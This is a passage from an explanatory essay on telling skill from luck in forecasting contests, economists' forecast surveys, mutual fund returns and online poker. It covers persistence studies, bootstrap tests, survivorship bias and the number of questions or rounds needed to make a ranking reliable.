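A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but it does so slowly. According to Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, the number of questions needed to find the best of n forecasters is proportional to n log n under the lottery, but only to log n under the usual rule if everyone is honest. They know of no meaningful competition that has used such a lottery.

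Srinivasan and colleagues propose keeping the usual contest but scoring each person against the average forecast of the most accurate other contestants, rather than against the outcome. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5% and happens anyway. The usual rule heavily penalises a good forecaster who said 6%. Their rule would compare that 6% with the top contestants' average, which might be 4%.

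One study compared scoring forecasters against the best contestants' average with scoring them against the outcomes, using the 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions in the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest. It scored everyone on random sets of 5 to 40 questions, then checked how well the scores predicted accuracy on ten other questions. For sets of the same size, scores against the best contestants' average predicted accuracy better. This suggests that part of the luck in a ranking comes from the scoring and that organisers can remove it without asking more questions. But the contest used ordinary rules, so the study could not test whether people would forecast more honestly if they knew they would be scored against the best contestants' average.

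### Tests on professional economists

Economists have been testing persistence for longer, on people who were not competing for a prize. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters and a similar survey by the European Central Bank each repeatedly collect forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment from a panel of experts. Some panel members inevitably have better records than others. *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?* (D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan, 2012) tested whether the differences in the US survey were larger than chance would produce.

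D'Agostino and colleagues used a bootstrap, which creates artificial data by resampling the real data. Shuffling the forecasts among the panel members produces imaginary forecasters who are all equally good, though some will still have excellent records by luck. If the best real record is no better than the best imaginary one, skill isn't needed to explain it. They found little support for the idea that the best forecasters were really better than the rest, though a small group did perform very poorly.

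Studies of the European survey have produced conflicting results. According to Central Banking's *ECB paper looks at professional inflation forecasters*, the economist Aidan Meyler applied a version of the same test to 20 years of data and found nobody who was consistently and significantly better or worse than the others. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, used different statistical methods on the same survey and found systematic differences that depended on how hard the economy was to predict. Some people were relatively more accurate in calm periods and others in volatile ones. A test that averages over both kinds of period could miss these abilities.

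The form of the forecast may also matter. Most of these tests used point forecasts, such as 2.1% inflation. In *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better*, Clements (2020) ran a bootstrap test on forecasts that spread probability over a range of outcomes and found that some individuals really were better. Clements considers whether this is because newcomers struggle with the more complex task, in which case experience would explain part of the difference.

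The paradox of skill explains much of the gap between these results and the Good Judgment Project's. Professional economists work from the same published statistics, and nearly all of them miss unexpected recessions, so they differ little in skill. Volunteers in a public tournament range from experts to people who guess. Finding a persistently poor group but no persistently excellent one also fits the earlier suspicion that consistently bad forecasters account for much of the correlation between seasons.

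In the M6 financial forecasting competition, which ran for twelve monthly rounds in 2022 and 2023, teams forecast how 100 shares and exchange-traded funds would perform relative to each other, and chose investments among them. The organisers concluded that teams found it very hard to beat the market consistently. This is only indirect evidence about persistence, because one team could be reliably better than another without either beating the market.

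### What happened to the Astral Codex Ten winners

The Astral Codex Ten contest is a more direct test because some of its top scorers have competed again. About 3,300 people forecast the 50 questions for 2023, spending at most five minutes on each. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), 5 of the 15 top scorers from 2022 entered again and finished, on average, at the 88th percentile, or about 395th. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, concluded that most winners are at around the 90th percentile in skill and owe the rest of their ranking to luck.

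This is the best evidence against the view that winners are merely lucky. If the results were all luck, the five should have averaged about the 50th percentile, and they would have averaged the 88th or higher only about once in 1,500 tries. On the bell-curve assumption, their average implies a correlation between the two years of about 0.65 if the blog averaged their percentiles, or about 0.5 if it averaged their scores. Five people are far too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but it is in the same range as the Good Judgment Project's.

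Even Aldous's simulation has a milder version of the same result. The typical winner was about the 100th-best of 300 forecasters, but was still clearly better than average. That winner scored one point worse than a perfect forecaster, while the average contestant scored three points worse.

The returning winners' 88th-percentile result in 2023 is limited evidence of skill for two reasons. Ten of the 15 top scorers did not return, and the five who did may have been the keenest or the most confident. The field was also fairly weak, since answering 50% to every question scored slightly better than getting the average score on each one. Alexander, who finished at the 54th percentile in 2022, was at the 88th in 2023, level with the returning winners. People labelled superforecasters in earlier tournaments also did well without dominating. The median superforecaster beat 84% of entrants in 2022,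 when there were 12 of them, and 70% in 2023, when there were 56.

The economist Ezra Karger, who co-invented the scoring rule that Srinivasan and colleagues propose, has one of the best individual records. Karger came 7th in 2022 and outscored all but four entrants in 2023. Alexander suspects that this was mostly repeatable skill. But Karger entered a separate section of the contest in 2023, where 460 people could see everyone else's forecasts and take as long as they liked. Karger started from market prices and the answers of selected superforecasters, then adjusted them. The 2023 result therefore shows skill at combining other people's forecasts, which may not be the skill that earned 7th place in 2022.

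Peter Wildeford, who won in 2025, placed 20th in 2022 (top 4%) and 65th in the five-minute section in 2023 (top 2%).

Who won in 2023 also depended on a detail of the scoring. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* reports that the rules were ambiguous and that a second way of calculating the scores produced a different set of winners, including Datscilly, who had been first on the forecasting site Metaculus's leaderboard from 2018 to 2021. The original winner of the five-minute section had no formal forecasting experience. In *Open Thread 323*, this person credits luck and a lot of time on Twitter, and mentions skipping questions they knew nothing about.

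Later contests have had fewer questions, which makes it harder for skill to decide first place. The 2022 contest had 71 and the 2023 contest had 50, while Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025) lists 36. With 36 questions, the error that gives a forecaster the best chance of winning in Aldous's model rises to about 0.17. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* says that the 2026 rankings will use only the forecasts standing on 17 January. This makes the ranking fairer because nobody can gain by updating late in the year.

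Astral Codex Ten named winners for 2024 and 2025 but did not report how earlier winners had fared. According to its *Open Thread 369* (2025), one of the 2024 winners had "only dabbled in predictions before". Apart from Wildeford, none of the top five for 2025 shares a name with any winner the blog profiled for 2022 or 2023, although many contestants use pseudonyms.

The Entropic Thoughts forecaster's results show how much an apparently good forecaster's rank can vary between contests. They came 2nd of 838 in a tournament in the last quarter of 2023, 552nd of 709 the next quarter, and 17th of 1,002 the quarter after that. Across nine contests they finished in the top 7% eight times. A judge who saw only one quarter's result could have overrated or underrated them.

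In 2023 the plain average of all entrants' forecasts reached the 95th percentile, while returning winners averaged the 88th. Metaculus, which gives more weight to people with good records, reached the 99.5th. Alexander concluded that most individuals who beat Metaculus in one year do so by luck, and that finding any who could do it consistently would take more than one contest.

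## Fund managers: luck, or skill that competition erases

Mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it, offer a much longer record than forecasting contests. Researchers have decades of monthly returns for thousands of active funds, whose managers pick shares in the hope of beating the market. The best funds in one period are rarely the best in the next. Sceptics conclude that the winners were lucky. Others argue that investors pour money into the best funds until the funds are too big to outperform, so even skilled managers stop repeating their success.

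### Why last year's winners did well again

*On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) uses the returns of 1,892 US share funds from 1962 to 1993, including funds that had closed. Every January, Carhart sorted the funds into ten equal groups by their return in the previous year and followed each group for the next twelve months. The top tenth then earned about 8 percentage points more than the bottom tenth, about a third of the 24-point gap in the ranking year. In the earlier model of skill and luck, that fraction implies a year-to-year correlation of about 0.33, a little below that of ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's polls.

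To see whether the 8 points came from skill, Carhart estimated each group's alpha (α), its return beyond what its exposure to known market factors would have earned:

fund return − Treasury bill rate = α + b × market + s × size + h × value + m × momentum + luck

The numbers b, s, h and m measure how strongly a fund moves with the whole market, with small companies, with shares that are cheap relative to their accounting value, and with shares that rose most over the past year. An investor can own all of these without any talent for picking individual companies, so only α counts as the manager's contribution.

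Momentum contributed most to the gap between the top and bottom groups. Shares that did well last year tend to go on doing well for a while, and Carhart's momentum factor earned 0.82% a month. The top group's exposure to it was 0.29 and the bottom group's was −0.09, so momentum gave the top group an advantage of (0.29 + 0.09) × 0.82 = 0.31% a month, almost half of the total gap of 0.67%.

| Source of the gap between the top and bottom tenths | Points a year |
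|---|---|
| Momentum, company size and value | 4.6 |
| Fund expenses | 0.7 |
| Trading costs | 1.0 |
| Unexplained | 1.7 |

Nearly all of the unexplained part came from the worst funds. The top group beat the ninth by 5.4 points, and Carhart could explain all but 0.1 points of that gap.

Carhart argued that the winning managers had not chosen momentum as a strategy. With so many funds, some will happen to own a lot of last year's best shares, and if they keep them they will probably have another good year, so luck in one round carries over into the next. Funds that seemed to follow momentum deliberately did no better, because trading costs used up the gains. More than 80% of the funds in the top tenth dropped out of it the next year (chance alone would remove 90%), and most of the advantage had gone after one year.

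High fees produce persistence among losing funds without showing how well their managers pick shares, because expensive funds usually stay expensive the next year. The worst tenth of funds charged 1.92% a year on average, against 1.22% for the group just above them, and each extra percentage point of expenses went with a return about 1.5 points lower.

Carhart's method can understate managers' skill. It gives managers no credit for deliberately buying momentum shares, although investors at the time could not buy an index fund that did this for them. Any alpha also depends on which factors the researcher includes. But later data have strengthened the sceptical case. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample*, repeated the test on the years after Carhart's data ended and found that the persistence was gone, so the original 8 points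 were not a lasting feature of the industry.

### Simulating a world without skill

One year's return is so noisy that ranking funds by it mostly separates the lucky from the unlucky. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) consider this an important weakness of persistence tests, since winners can fail to repeat even when managers differ in skill. They instead use each fund's whole history to test whether the best records were better than luck could produce.

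The economist Cochrane explains the logic by noting that if luck gives a fund's yearly return a standard deviation of σ, it gives the average over T years a standard deviation of only σ/√T. Suppose σ is 10 percentage points. Over 25 years, the averages of equally good funds should then have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the actual standard deviation is 2.5 points, skill must account for the rest, a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 2²) = 1.5 points.

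Funds open and close at different times, and their returns don't follow a bell curve, so researchers simulate luck with a bootstrap, the resampling method that D'Agostino and colleagues used on economists. They estimate each fund's alpha and subtract it from the fund's monthly returns, leaving realistic ups and downs but a true alpha of zero. Then they draw months at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and estimate alpha again, which can now differ from zero only by luck. After thousands of repetitions, they know how good the best funds would look if no manager had skill.

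Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, found evidence of skill among 1,788 US funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. After costs, 29 funds had an alpha above 10% a year, compared with nine expected from luck alone. This implies that about 20 of the 29 managers were skilled, though the test cannot identify which ones. The skilled managers were mostly in growth funds, which buy shares in fast-growing companies. Luck could explain the results of even the most successful income funds, and the evidence of skill was weaker after 1990.

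Fama and French reached a much bleaker conclusion from 3,156 funds between 1984 and 2006. They ran 10,000 simulations and compared t-statistics (each fund's alpha divided by its standard error) so that a short, erratic record would not count for more than a long, steady one. The table gives the t-statistic at several ranks among the funds.

| Position in the field | Simulated, no skill | Real funds before fees | Real funds after fees |
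|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.19 | −2.84 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.62 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.01 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 2.04 | 1.54 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 3.03 | 2.47 |

After fees, real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every rank, and the top 1% only matched them. The real fund at the 90th percentile had beaten its benchmark by more than 3.3% a year for as long as it had been in the data, but the simulated fund at that rank did better in about 90% of the simulations. The after-fee comparison is a demanding standard, because a simulated manager with zero alpha after fees has just enough skill to earn back the fees.

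Before fees, the best funds did better than luck alone would produce and the worst did worse, so managers do differ in skill. Fama and French estimate that true alpha before fees has a standard deviation of about 1.25 points a year. The average fund's alpha, estimated from its full record (about nine years on average), has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The reliability of estimated alpha is therefore r = 1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²), or about 0.12.

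Because that figure is so low, picking winners did not pay. A fund two standard deviations above average would show an alpha of about 7.2% a year before fees, but regression to the mean cuts its expected alpha to 0.12 × 7.2, or about 0.9%. The average fund charged about 1.3%, so even an investor who picked that high performer should have expected to fall slightly behind. With this much noise, it can take decades of returns to tell good managers from lucky ones.

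Fama and French attribute part of their disagreement with Kosowski and colleagues to the simulations. Kosowski and colleagues simulated each fund separately, but funds own many of the same shares and tend to get lucky together, so Fama and French drew the same months for every fund. Kosowski and colleagues had found that the real 95th percentile beat more than 99% of their simulations. With the Fama and French method on the same years, that fell to 82%, and to 68% when they also included funds with short histories.

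Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on artificial data in which they knew which funds were skilled. The Kosowski method falsely detected skill around 40% of the time in some tests where the rate should have been 10%. The Fama and French method missed real skill too often. A young fund with 23 months of returns might get only 11 in a simulated history, and very short histories produce extreme t-statistics. This made the luckiest simulated funds look too good, and so harder for real funds to beat. Harvey and Liu's corrected tests gave a result between those of the two methods.

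Even a corrected test has trouble finding skill. In one set of five-year simulations, Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds real skill, and their best version of the test detected any skill among the funds only 22% of the time. The best skilled fund had an average alpha of about 11% a year, and the luckiest unskilled fund did better. The same thing happened in Aldous's simulated forecasting tournaments. In the UK, Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) found that the average manager failed to beat the market after fees under both methods they used.

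### What the scorecards count

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which sells the indices that many index funds follow, publishes a simpler test each year. It has a commercial interest in bad news about active managers, but its data include funds that have since closed. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues) reports that 50 of the 173 large-cap funds (funds that buy shares in big companies) in the top quarter in 2023, or 29%, stayed there in both 2024 and 2025. Chance alone predicts 6.25%, or about 11 funds. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* (Di Gioia, Ganti and Malinowski) reports that none of the top-quarter large-cap funds from 2022 stayed there for the next two years.

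The scorecard also follows 505 US share funds of all sizes that were in the top quarter in 2021. None of them stayed there every year through 2025. By chance alone, each fund would have had a 0.25⁴, or 0.39%, probability of doing so, which gives about two survivors on average and none about 14% of the time. The result is consistent with luck, but also with a modest amount of skill.

The two large-cap results are much harder to explain by luck. If each fund's luck were independent of the others', fewer than one in 40,000 groups of around 170 funds would have no repeats, and practically none would have 50. The funds' results must have been linked.

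The probable link is investment style. Suppose that half of all funds buy growth shares and half buy cheaper "value" shares, that no manager has any skill, and that a coin toss decides which style wins each year. The top quarter then consists entirely of funds in the winning style. If that style wins again, each of these funds has a 50% chance of staying in the top quarter, and after a third win 25% of the original group will have stayed there throughout. If the style loses in either later year, none will. Over many years the average is 6.25%, the same as for independent luck, but each year's scorecard shows either 25% or zero.

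The real figures look much like this. Growth shares fell much further than value shares in 2022, then led the market in 2023 and 2024. Of the large-cap funds in the top quarter in 2023, 76% were there again in 2024. Of those in the top quarter in 2021, 20% stayed there in 2022 and none in 2023.

Over longer periods, rankings have sometimes reversed, which neither skill nor independent luck would produce. Of the large-cap funds in the bottom quarter for the three years to 2022, 49% were in the top quarter for the next three, while 6% of the top quarter stayed there. Of the best small-company funds in the five years to 2020, 58% fell to the bottom quarter over the next five. Luck would produce repeats at the chance rate, though Ganti and colleagues treat below-chance rates as evidence of luck. A single year's repeat rate, high or low, may mostly reflect which style was in fashion. Testing managers'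 skill would require comparing funds within a style or removing the style's effect with a formula like Carhart's.

### Funds that disappear

Omitting closed funds can distort a persistence test even more than a shared style. By the end of 1993, about a third of the funds in Carhart's sample had closed. On average, these had managed $47 million, compared with $269 million for the survivors, and had charged higher fees. Most commercial databases of the time left them out, which created survivorship bias, the error of judging a group only by its surviving members.

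Survivorship bias can make performance look persistent even when no fund has skill. Suppose there are 400 unskilled funds. Half are risky and beat or trail the market by 20 points each year at random, while the other half are cautious and differ from it by 2 points. Any fund that trails by 20 points closes and disappears from the database. After two years, the database contains the 200 cautious funds and 50 risky ones that beat the market both years. Those 50 were the best survivors in each year, which looks like perfect persistence. With the closed funds included, 100 risky funds beat the market in the first year, and half of them trailed it in the second.

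Researchers can also introduce this bias through their rules for including funds. Kosowski and colleagues required five years of returns, and Fama and French found that this requirement made the best managers look better. Fund companies also distort the data when they start several funds privately and open only the successful ones to the public, because the good early returns then enter the databases. Fama and French avoided most of this second distortion by ignoring a fund until it held $5 million. They also started their sample in 1984 because many funds in earlier records reported returns only once a year, and those funds had earned 5.29 percentage points a year less than the rest.

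Keeping closed funds in the data solves this problem, but it also lowers the repeat rate expected by chance. Ganti and colleagues write that if results were random, half of the winners over one five-year period should win again over the next, and that equity funds "fell well short" of this. Of the 916 funds in the top half for 2015 to 2020, only 30% repeated. But 11% later closed or merged and another 25% changed style, so 36% could not repeat in the same category. Among the funds that S&P could still rank, 47% repeated, so most of the shortfall is due to the missing funds.

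### Skill that investors use up

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, argue that winning fund managers can be skilled even if they don't repeat their success. A good investment idea works only for a limited amount of money. A manager with $10 million can buy an underpriced share with little effect on its price, but one with $10 billion pushes up the price by buying. Investors watch past returns and move their money to whoever seems best. They stop when the fund is so large that they expect no higher return from it than from an index fund.

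In the simplest version of the model, investors' expected gain over an index fund is

φ − aq − f

where φ is the return they think the manager could earn on the first dollar, q is the size of the fund, a is how quickly trading costs rise with size, and f is the fee. Money flows in or out until this equals zero, so the fund's size settles at q = (φ − f) / a. Suppose the fee is 1.5% and every $100 million adds one point of trading costs.

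| Return on the first dollar (φ) | Fund size | Trading costs | Fee | Investors' expected gain | Fees a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $100 million | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0 | $1.5 million |
| 4.0% | $250 million | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0 | $3.75 million |
| 6.5% | $500 million | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0 | $7.5 million |

The third manager is much better than the first, but investors in either fund can expect the same return. The difference in skill shows up in fund size and the manager's pay.

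Now suppose the second manager beats the index by 10 points in the fund's first year. Berk and Green assume that skill has a standard deviation of 6 points across managers and that luck has one of 20 points a year. Investors should then attribute 6² / (6² + 20²), or about 8%, of the surprise to skill. This is the formula for regression to the mean with a reliability of 0.08. Their estimate of the manager's skill rises from 4% to about 4.8%, and the fund grows to about $330 million. At that size, the extra trading costs cancel the return from the extra skill, and the expected gain is zero again. A researcher who sorted such funds by past return would find no persistence, even though the managers differ in skill and investors are right to chase performance.

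Berk and Green fitted a fuller version of the model to data on fund survival and investor flows, and estimated that about 80% of managers could beat their fees on the first dollar they managed. This estimate is of ability at a size at which almost nobody operates, so it doesn't contradict the small differences that Fama and French found. It depends on the model being right, because nobody observes first-dollar returns directly.

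The worst funds are a useful test of Berk and Green's theory, because Carhart could not explain why they kept underperforming. In that theory, investors should leave a bad fund until it is small enough to perform normally. Berk and Tonks (2007), in *Return Persistence and Fund Flows in the Worst Performing Mutual Funds*, found that poor performance persisted, as the theory predicts, in funds that had done badly two years running and whose investors had not withdrawn their money.

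Fama and French raise two objections to the model. First, it implies that investors break even after fees, but in their data the average fund's investors trailed the market by about 0.9 percentage points a year. Second, it has active investors as a group beating the market before costs. This is impossible because all investors together own the whole market, so before costs one active investor can beat it only if another falls behind. Mutual funds could still win at other investors' expense, but Fama and French found that funds as a whole earned almost exactly the market return before fees. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argued that the model mishandles changes in a fund's size caused by its own investment returns.

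### Measuring skill in dollars

If a manager's success makes the fund larger instead of raising its percentage return, the percentage return is a poor measure of skill. In *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2015) multiplied each fund's pre-fee return above its benchmark by the amount of money it managed. By this measure, a $50 million fund that beats its benchmark by 4% adds $2 million, while a $10 billion fund that beats it by 0.1% adds $10 million. The data covered more than 6,000 funds from 1975 to 2011, according to *Measuring Active Managers' Value Added* (2019), the Investment Adviser Association's summary of the study.

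The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and large differences between funds lasted up to ten years. Managers' current pay also predicted their future performance, which suggests that investors could tell who was good. The $3.2 million is before fees, and in Berk and Green's theory the managers keep the gains, so the trade association's summary is misleading when it describes the sum as value added "for investors".

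The average is only just consistent with Fama and French's findings. The funds they studied managed $648 million on average, so adding $3.2 million would take an alpha of about 0.5% a year before fees. Their estimates ranged from −0.05% to 0.13%, depending on the formula. The standard error was about 0.33 points, so these estimates are less than two standard errors below 0.5%.

The ten-year persistence is harder to interpret because fund size also persists. If every fund had the same small positive alpha, large funds would still add more dollars than small ones every year. Berk and van Binsbergen would presumably reply that earning the same percentage on far more money takes more skill, which is plausible if trading costs rise with size as steeply as their theory requires. The persistence is therefore stronger evidence of skill for people who already accept that part of the theory.

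### Which results separate the two explanations

Both explanations predict that buying last year's winners will not make investors rich, so the main finding of the persistence tests does not distinguish between them. Luck easily explains the accidental momentum investors and the impressive ten-year records, which simulations without skill can match. But it doesn't explain why the best funds beat the simulations before fees, or why losers keep losing when their investors stay. Competition explains both, along with the rewards that successful managers receive. It does not easily explain the average investor's losses after fees, and it does not explain the reversals in the scorecards, which changes in fashion explain better.

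Private-equity investors cannot move their money so freely. A private-equity firm buys whole companies with a fixed sum that its investors usually commit for about ten years. When a fund does well, outsiders cannot add money to it, and they may not get into the next one. Berk and Green's process should therefore work more slowly, and persistence has been stronger. Firms with one successful fund have tended to do well with the next, though this has weakened among firms that buy established companies. Skill is one possible reason, but successful firms also get offered better deals, and two successive funds can overlap in time, so the same lucky period may count twice.

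Success can erase itself in the way Berk and Green describe only if other people see a contestant's results and respond in a way that makes the later ones worse. That doesn't happen in a forecasting tournament scored by accuracy, because any number of people can copy a good forecaster without making that forecaster's next prediction less accurate. If the top forecasters fail to repeat, competition for their skill can't be the reason. The explanation has to be luck, a change in the forecasters, or a field in which everyone is about equally good.

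This conclusion is a little weaker when it rests on rankings, because rivals who learn from a winner can overtake even if the winner's forecasts get no worse, as may have happened to MacKay. Scoring forecasts against outcomes, on questions of similar difficulty, would show whether the winner had declined or rivals had improved. Prediction markets are more like investment funds, because a trader who bets on a mispriced event moves the price and reduces the remaining profit. This competition, along with the luck of large bets, may help explain why traders' ranks persisted less than those of poll forecasters in the Good Judgment Project.

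## How many rounds are needed

The number of rounds needed depends on what one wants to know. Two rounds can show that skill exists in a large field. Showing that one contestant is better than another often takes hundreds of questions. Picking the few best out of thousands is harder still, because a large field always contains people who have been lucky several times in a row.

### Whether there is any skill in the field

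If results are all luck, the correlation between contestants' ranks in two rounds averages zero, but in any one pair of rounds it will differ from zero by chance, typically by about 1/√n with n contestants. So adding contestants helps as much as adding rounds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 47 contestants if the correlation is 0.4, 194 if it is 0.2 and 783 if it is 0.1.

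The Good Judgment Project's ordinary traders easily pass this test. Their ranks in two seasons correlated at only 0.18, but with 508 traders, that is about four times the correlation chance would typically produce. Some traders were better than others, although one season's rank is weak evidence of any particular trader's skill. The test assumes that each contestant's luck is independent, so hundreds of funds that follow two or three investment styles may provide no more information than a handful of independent ones.

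Online poker offers much larger samples. *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) used 456 million observations, each of one player in one hand, from a year of cash games. It sorted the 36,570 people who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months into ten groups by their average winnings in that period. The top tenth had won about 33 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes), and the bottom tenth had lost 36. Over the next six months the top group won 5 and the bottom group lost 6, so the gap between them was about 16% of its original size. These averages are before the site's commission and give more weight to people who played more.

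The correlation between players' ranks in the two half-years was only 0.10, partly because some people played few hands in the second. With more than 20,000 players, a correlation of 0.10 is still over fourteen times what chance would typically produce.

Many countries restrict games of chance more than games of skill, so lawyers want to know whether poker is a game of skill or chance. Fiedler and Rock (2009), in *Quantifying Skill in Games*, define a "critical repetition frequency", the number of repetitions at which skill starts to outweigh chance. From data on 51,761 players, they concluded that poker was a game of skill, but only for that sample. Potter van Loon and colleagues used simulations to put the threshold at about 1,500 hands. Their criterion, as The Conversation's *Hard evidence* explains it, is that skilled players do better than relatively unskilled ones at least three quarters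 of the time, which they do after 1,471 hands.

Being ahead three quarters of the time is a low bar for judging an individual, since it is only halfway between a coin toss and certainty. If luck follows a bell curve, the better of two players would need about 8,700 hands to be ahead 95% of the time. Most people never play enough hands to reach either level. The median player in the data played 71 hands, though many probably also played at stakes the data did not cover. Discover's *Is poker a game of skill or luck?* describes an earlier analysis of online games in which skill seemed to emerge after about 1,000 hands, and most players had far fewer. Poker results can therefore depend mostly on skill for regulars but mostly on chance for everyone else.

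### How many rounds make a ranking reliable

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over several rounds. If one round has reliability r, the average of k rounds has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging leaves the variance due to skill unchanged and divides the variance due to luck by k. A common target is a reliability of 0.8. Solving the formula for k gives

k = 4(1 − r) / r

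At 0.8, the spread of skill across the field is exactly twice the spread of the luck that remains in the averages.

| Reliability of one round | Where a figure like this comes from | Rounds needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Good Judgment Project, one year's accuracy with the next | 2 |
| 0.44 | Ordinary poll forecasters, third and fourth seasons | 5 |
| 0.37 | Ordinary poll forecasters, second and third seasons | 7 |
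| 0.2 | Ordinary prediction-market traders | 16 |
| 0.12 | US mutual funds, a nine-year record | 30 |
| 0.1 | Online poker players, half-years | 36 |

Sixteen nine-month seasons are twelve years of trading, and thirty nine-year fund records are about 270 years. No fund manager works for 270 years, so returns alone can almost never identify a good one.

These counts are hard to compare because a round has no fixed length, so it is better to count questions. If skill and luck contribute equally to scores after c questions, the reliability after n questions is n / (n + c), and it takes 4c questions to reach 0.8. For the Good Judgment Project's solo forecasters, scores on two halves of about 56 questions each had a correlation of 0.75. This implies that c is about 19, so they needed about 75 questions to reach 0.8.

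A second tournament, the 2019 season that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, gives a similar answer. The correlation between its first and second halves was 0.54, and participants answered about 27 questions in each half. This makes c about 23, so a reliability of 0.8 takes about 94 questions. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a writer who took part in the Good Judgment Project, also estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The standard method in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* is to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%.

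Yet the table shows that poll forecasters needed five to seven seasons of more than 100 questions each. This is partly because the leaderboard's treatment of skipped questions made a season much shorter for many people than it looked. The rest may be due to accuracy that lasts only one season.

The Good Judgment Project's figures allow an estimate of that temporary part. Accuracy over a whole season had a reliability of about 0.86, but correlated at 0.65 with the next year's accuracy. The difference, about 0.21, is the share of the variance that was consistent within a year but did not carry over. More questions in the same season cannot remove it, so even an endless season would measure lasting skill with a reliability of only 0.65 / 0.86, or 0.76, while the average of two ordinary seasons would reach 0.79. The estimate is rough because the 0.86 and 0.65 come from different groups of forecasters,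 but it suggests that spreading questions over time is better than adding more to one season.

### Whether one contestant is better than another

To compare two contestants, take the gap between their scores on each question and average it. The number of questions needed is

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

where d is the true average gap and s is the standard deviation of the gap from question to question. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the 5% significance level, and 0.84, which gives the better contestant an 80% chance of reaching it.

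If one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.02 on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, then detecting this difference takes n = (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 28², or about 780 questions. That is more than the Good Judgment Project asked in four seasons.

MacKay shows that the spread, s, is at most the root-mean-square difference between the two people's forecasts, so a spread of 0.2 fits two people who typically disagree by 20 percentage points or a little more. Two people who agree more closely have a smaller spread, but the gap between their scores usually shrinks even faster, so more questions are needed. If one forecaster is perfect and the other is always off by e, the gap is e² and the spread is at most e, so n is about (2.8 / e)². Detecting errors of 20 points takes about 200 questions, compared with 780 for 10 points and 3,100 for 5 points.

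In MacKay's example, a forecaster who is always off by 10 points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, but only a 2% chance over 400. Proving who is better takes more questions, because even after 400 the perfect forecaster has only an even chance of a statistically significant lead. In York's tournament of 64 matches, MacKay could confidently rank the top 15 to 20 entrants only to within about three to five places either way.

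All of this assumes that both people answer the same questions, so a surprising outcome hurts both of them. If they answer different questions, their luck no longer cancels out. Suppose each person's score has a standard deviation of 0.25 from question to question. The gap between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √2, or about 0.35, and detecting a true gap of 0.02 takes about 2,450 questions each.

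Investors use the same arithmetic with years in place of questions. A fund's information ratio (IR) is its average yearly return above a benchmark, divided by the year-to-year variability of that excess return. After T years, the excess return is on average IR × √T standard errors above zero. A manager with an information ratio of 0.5, which is very good, takes (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years to get two standard errors above zero, and even then has only about a 50% chance of having passed the test. Reaching the 80% chance used in the Brier example takes about 31 years.

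Comparing a winner with the whole field takes more evidence than comparing two people chosen in advance. If someone must be shown to beat all 299 rivals in a field of 300, and the 5% allowance for error is split equally among the comparisons, the number of questions needed rises from 780 to about 2,100. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that any contest, whatever its scoring rule, needs a number of events at least proportional to log(n) / ε² to be likely to pick someone within ε of the best of n forecasters. Going from 100 entrants to 10,000 therefore doubles the minimum, and halving ε quadruples it. The theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so it can't be used to calculate how many questions a given contest needs.

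### Lucky survivors and strict cuts

People who want only the top few often run a series of cuts. If 3,000 people are all guessing and only the top 10% go through in each of three rounds, on average 300 survive the first round, 30 the second and 3 the third. There is a 95% chance that at least one person will finish in the top 10% all three times by luck alone.

The chance that someone with such a record is skilled depends on how many skilled people entered. Suppose the 3,000 guessers are joined by 30 experts, each of whom makes the top 10% half of the time. After three cuts, about four experts and three guessers remain, so each survivor has only slightly more than a 50% chance of being an expert. A fourth cut leaves, on average, about two experts and 0.3 guessers. Experts then make up a much larger share of the survivors, but about 28 of the 30 have been eliminated.

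Ability in real fields covers a range instead of falling into two types. The table below gives the results for 3,000 people whose skill and luck follow bell curves, with a reliability of 0.4 per round. The 60 most skilled people are the top 2%, the share that the Good Judgment Project promoted.

| Rule | People kept | How many of the 60 most skilled are among them |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10% score in each of three rounds | 32 | 15 |
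| Best 32 by average over three rounds | 32 | 18 |
| Best 300 by average over three rounds | 300 | 52 |

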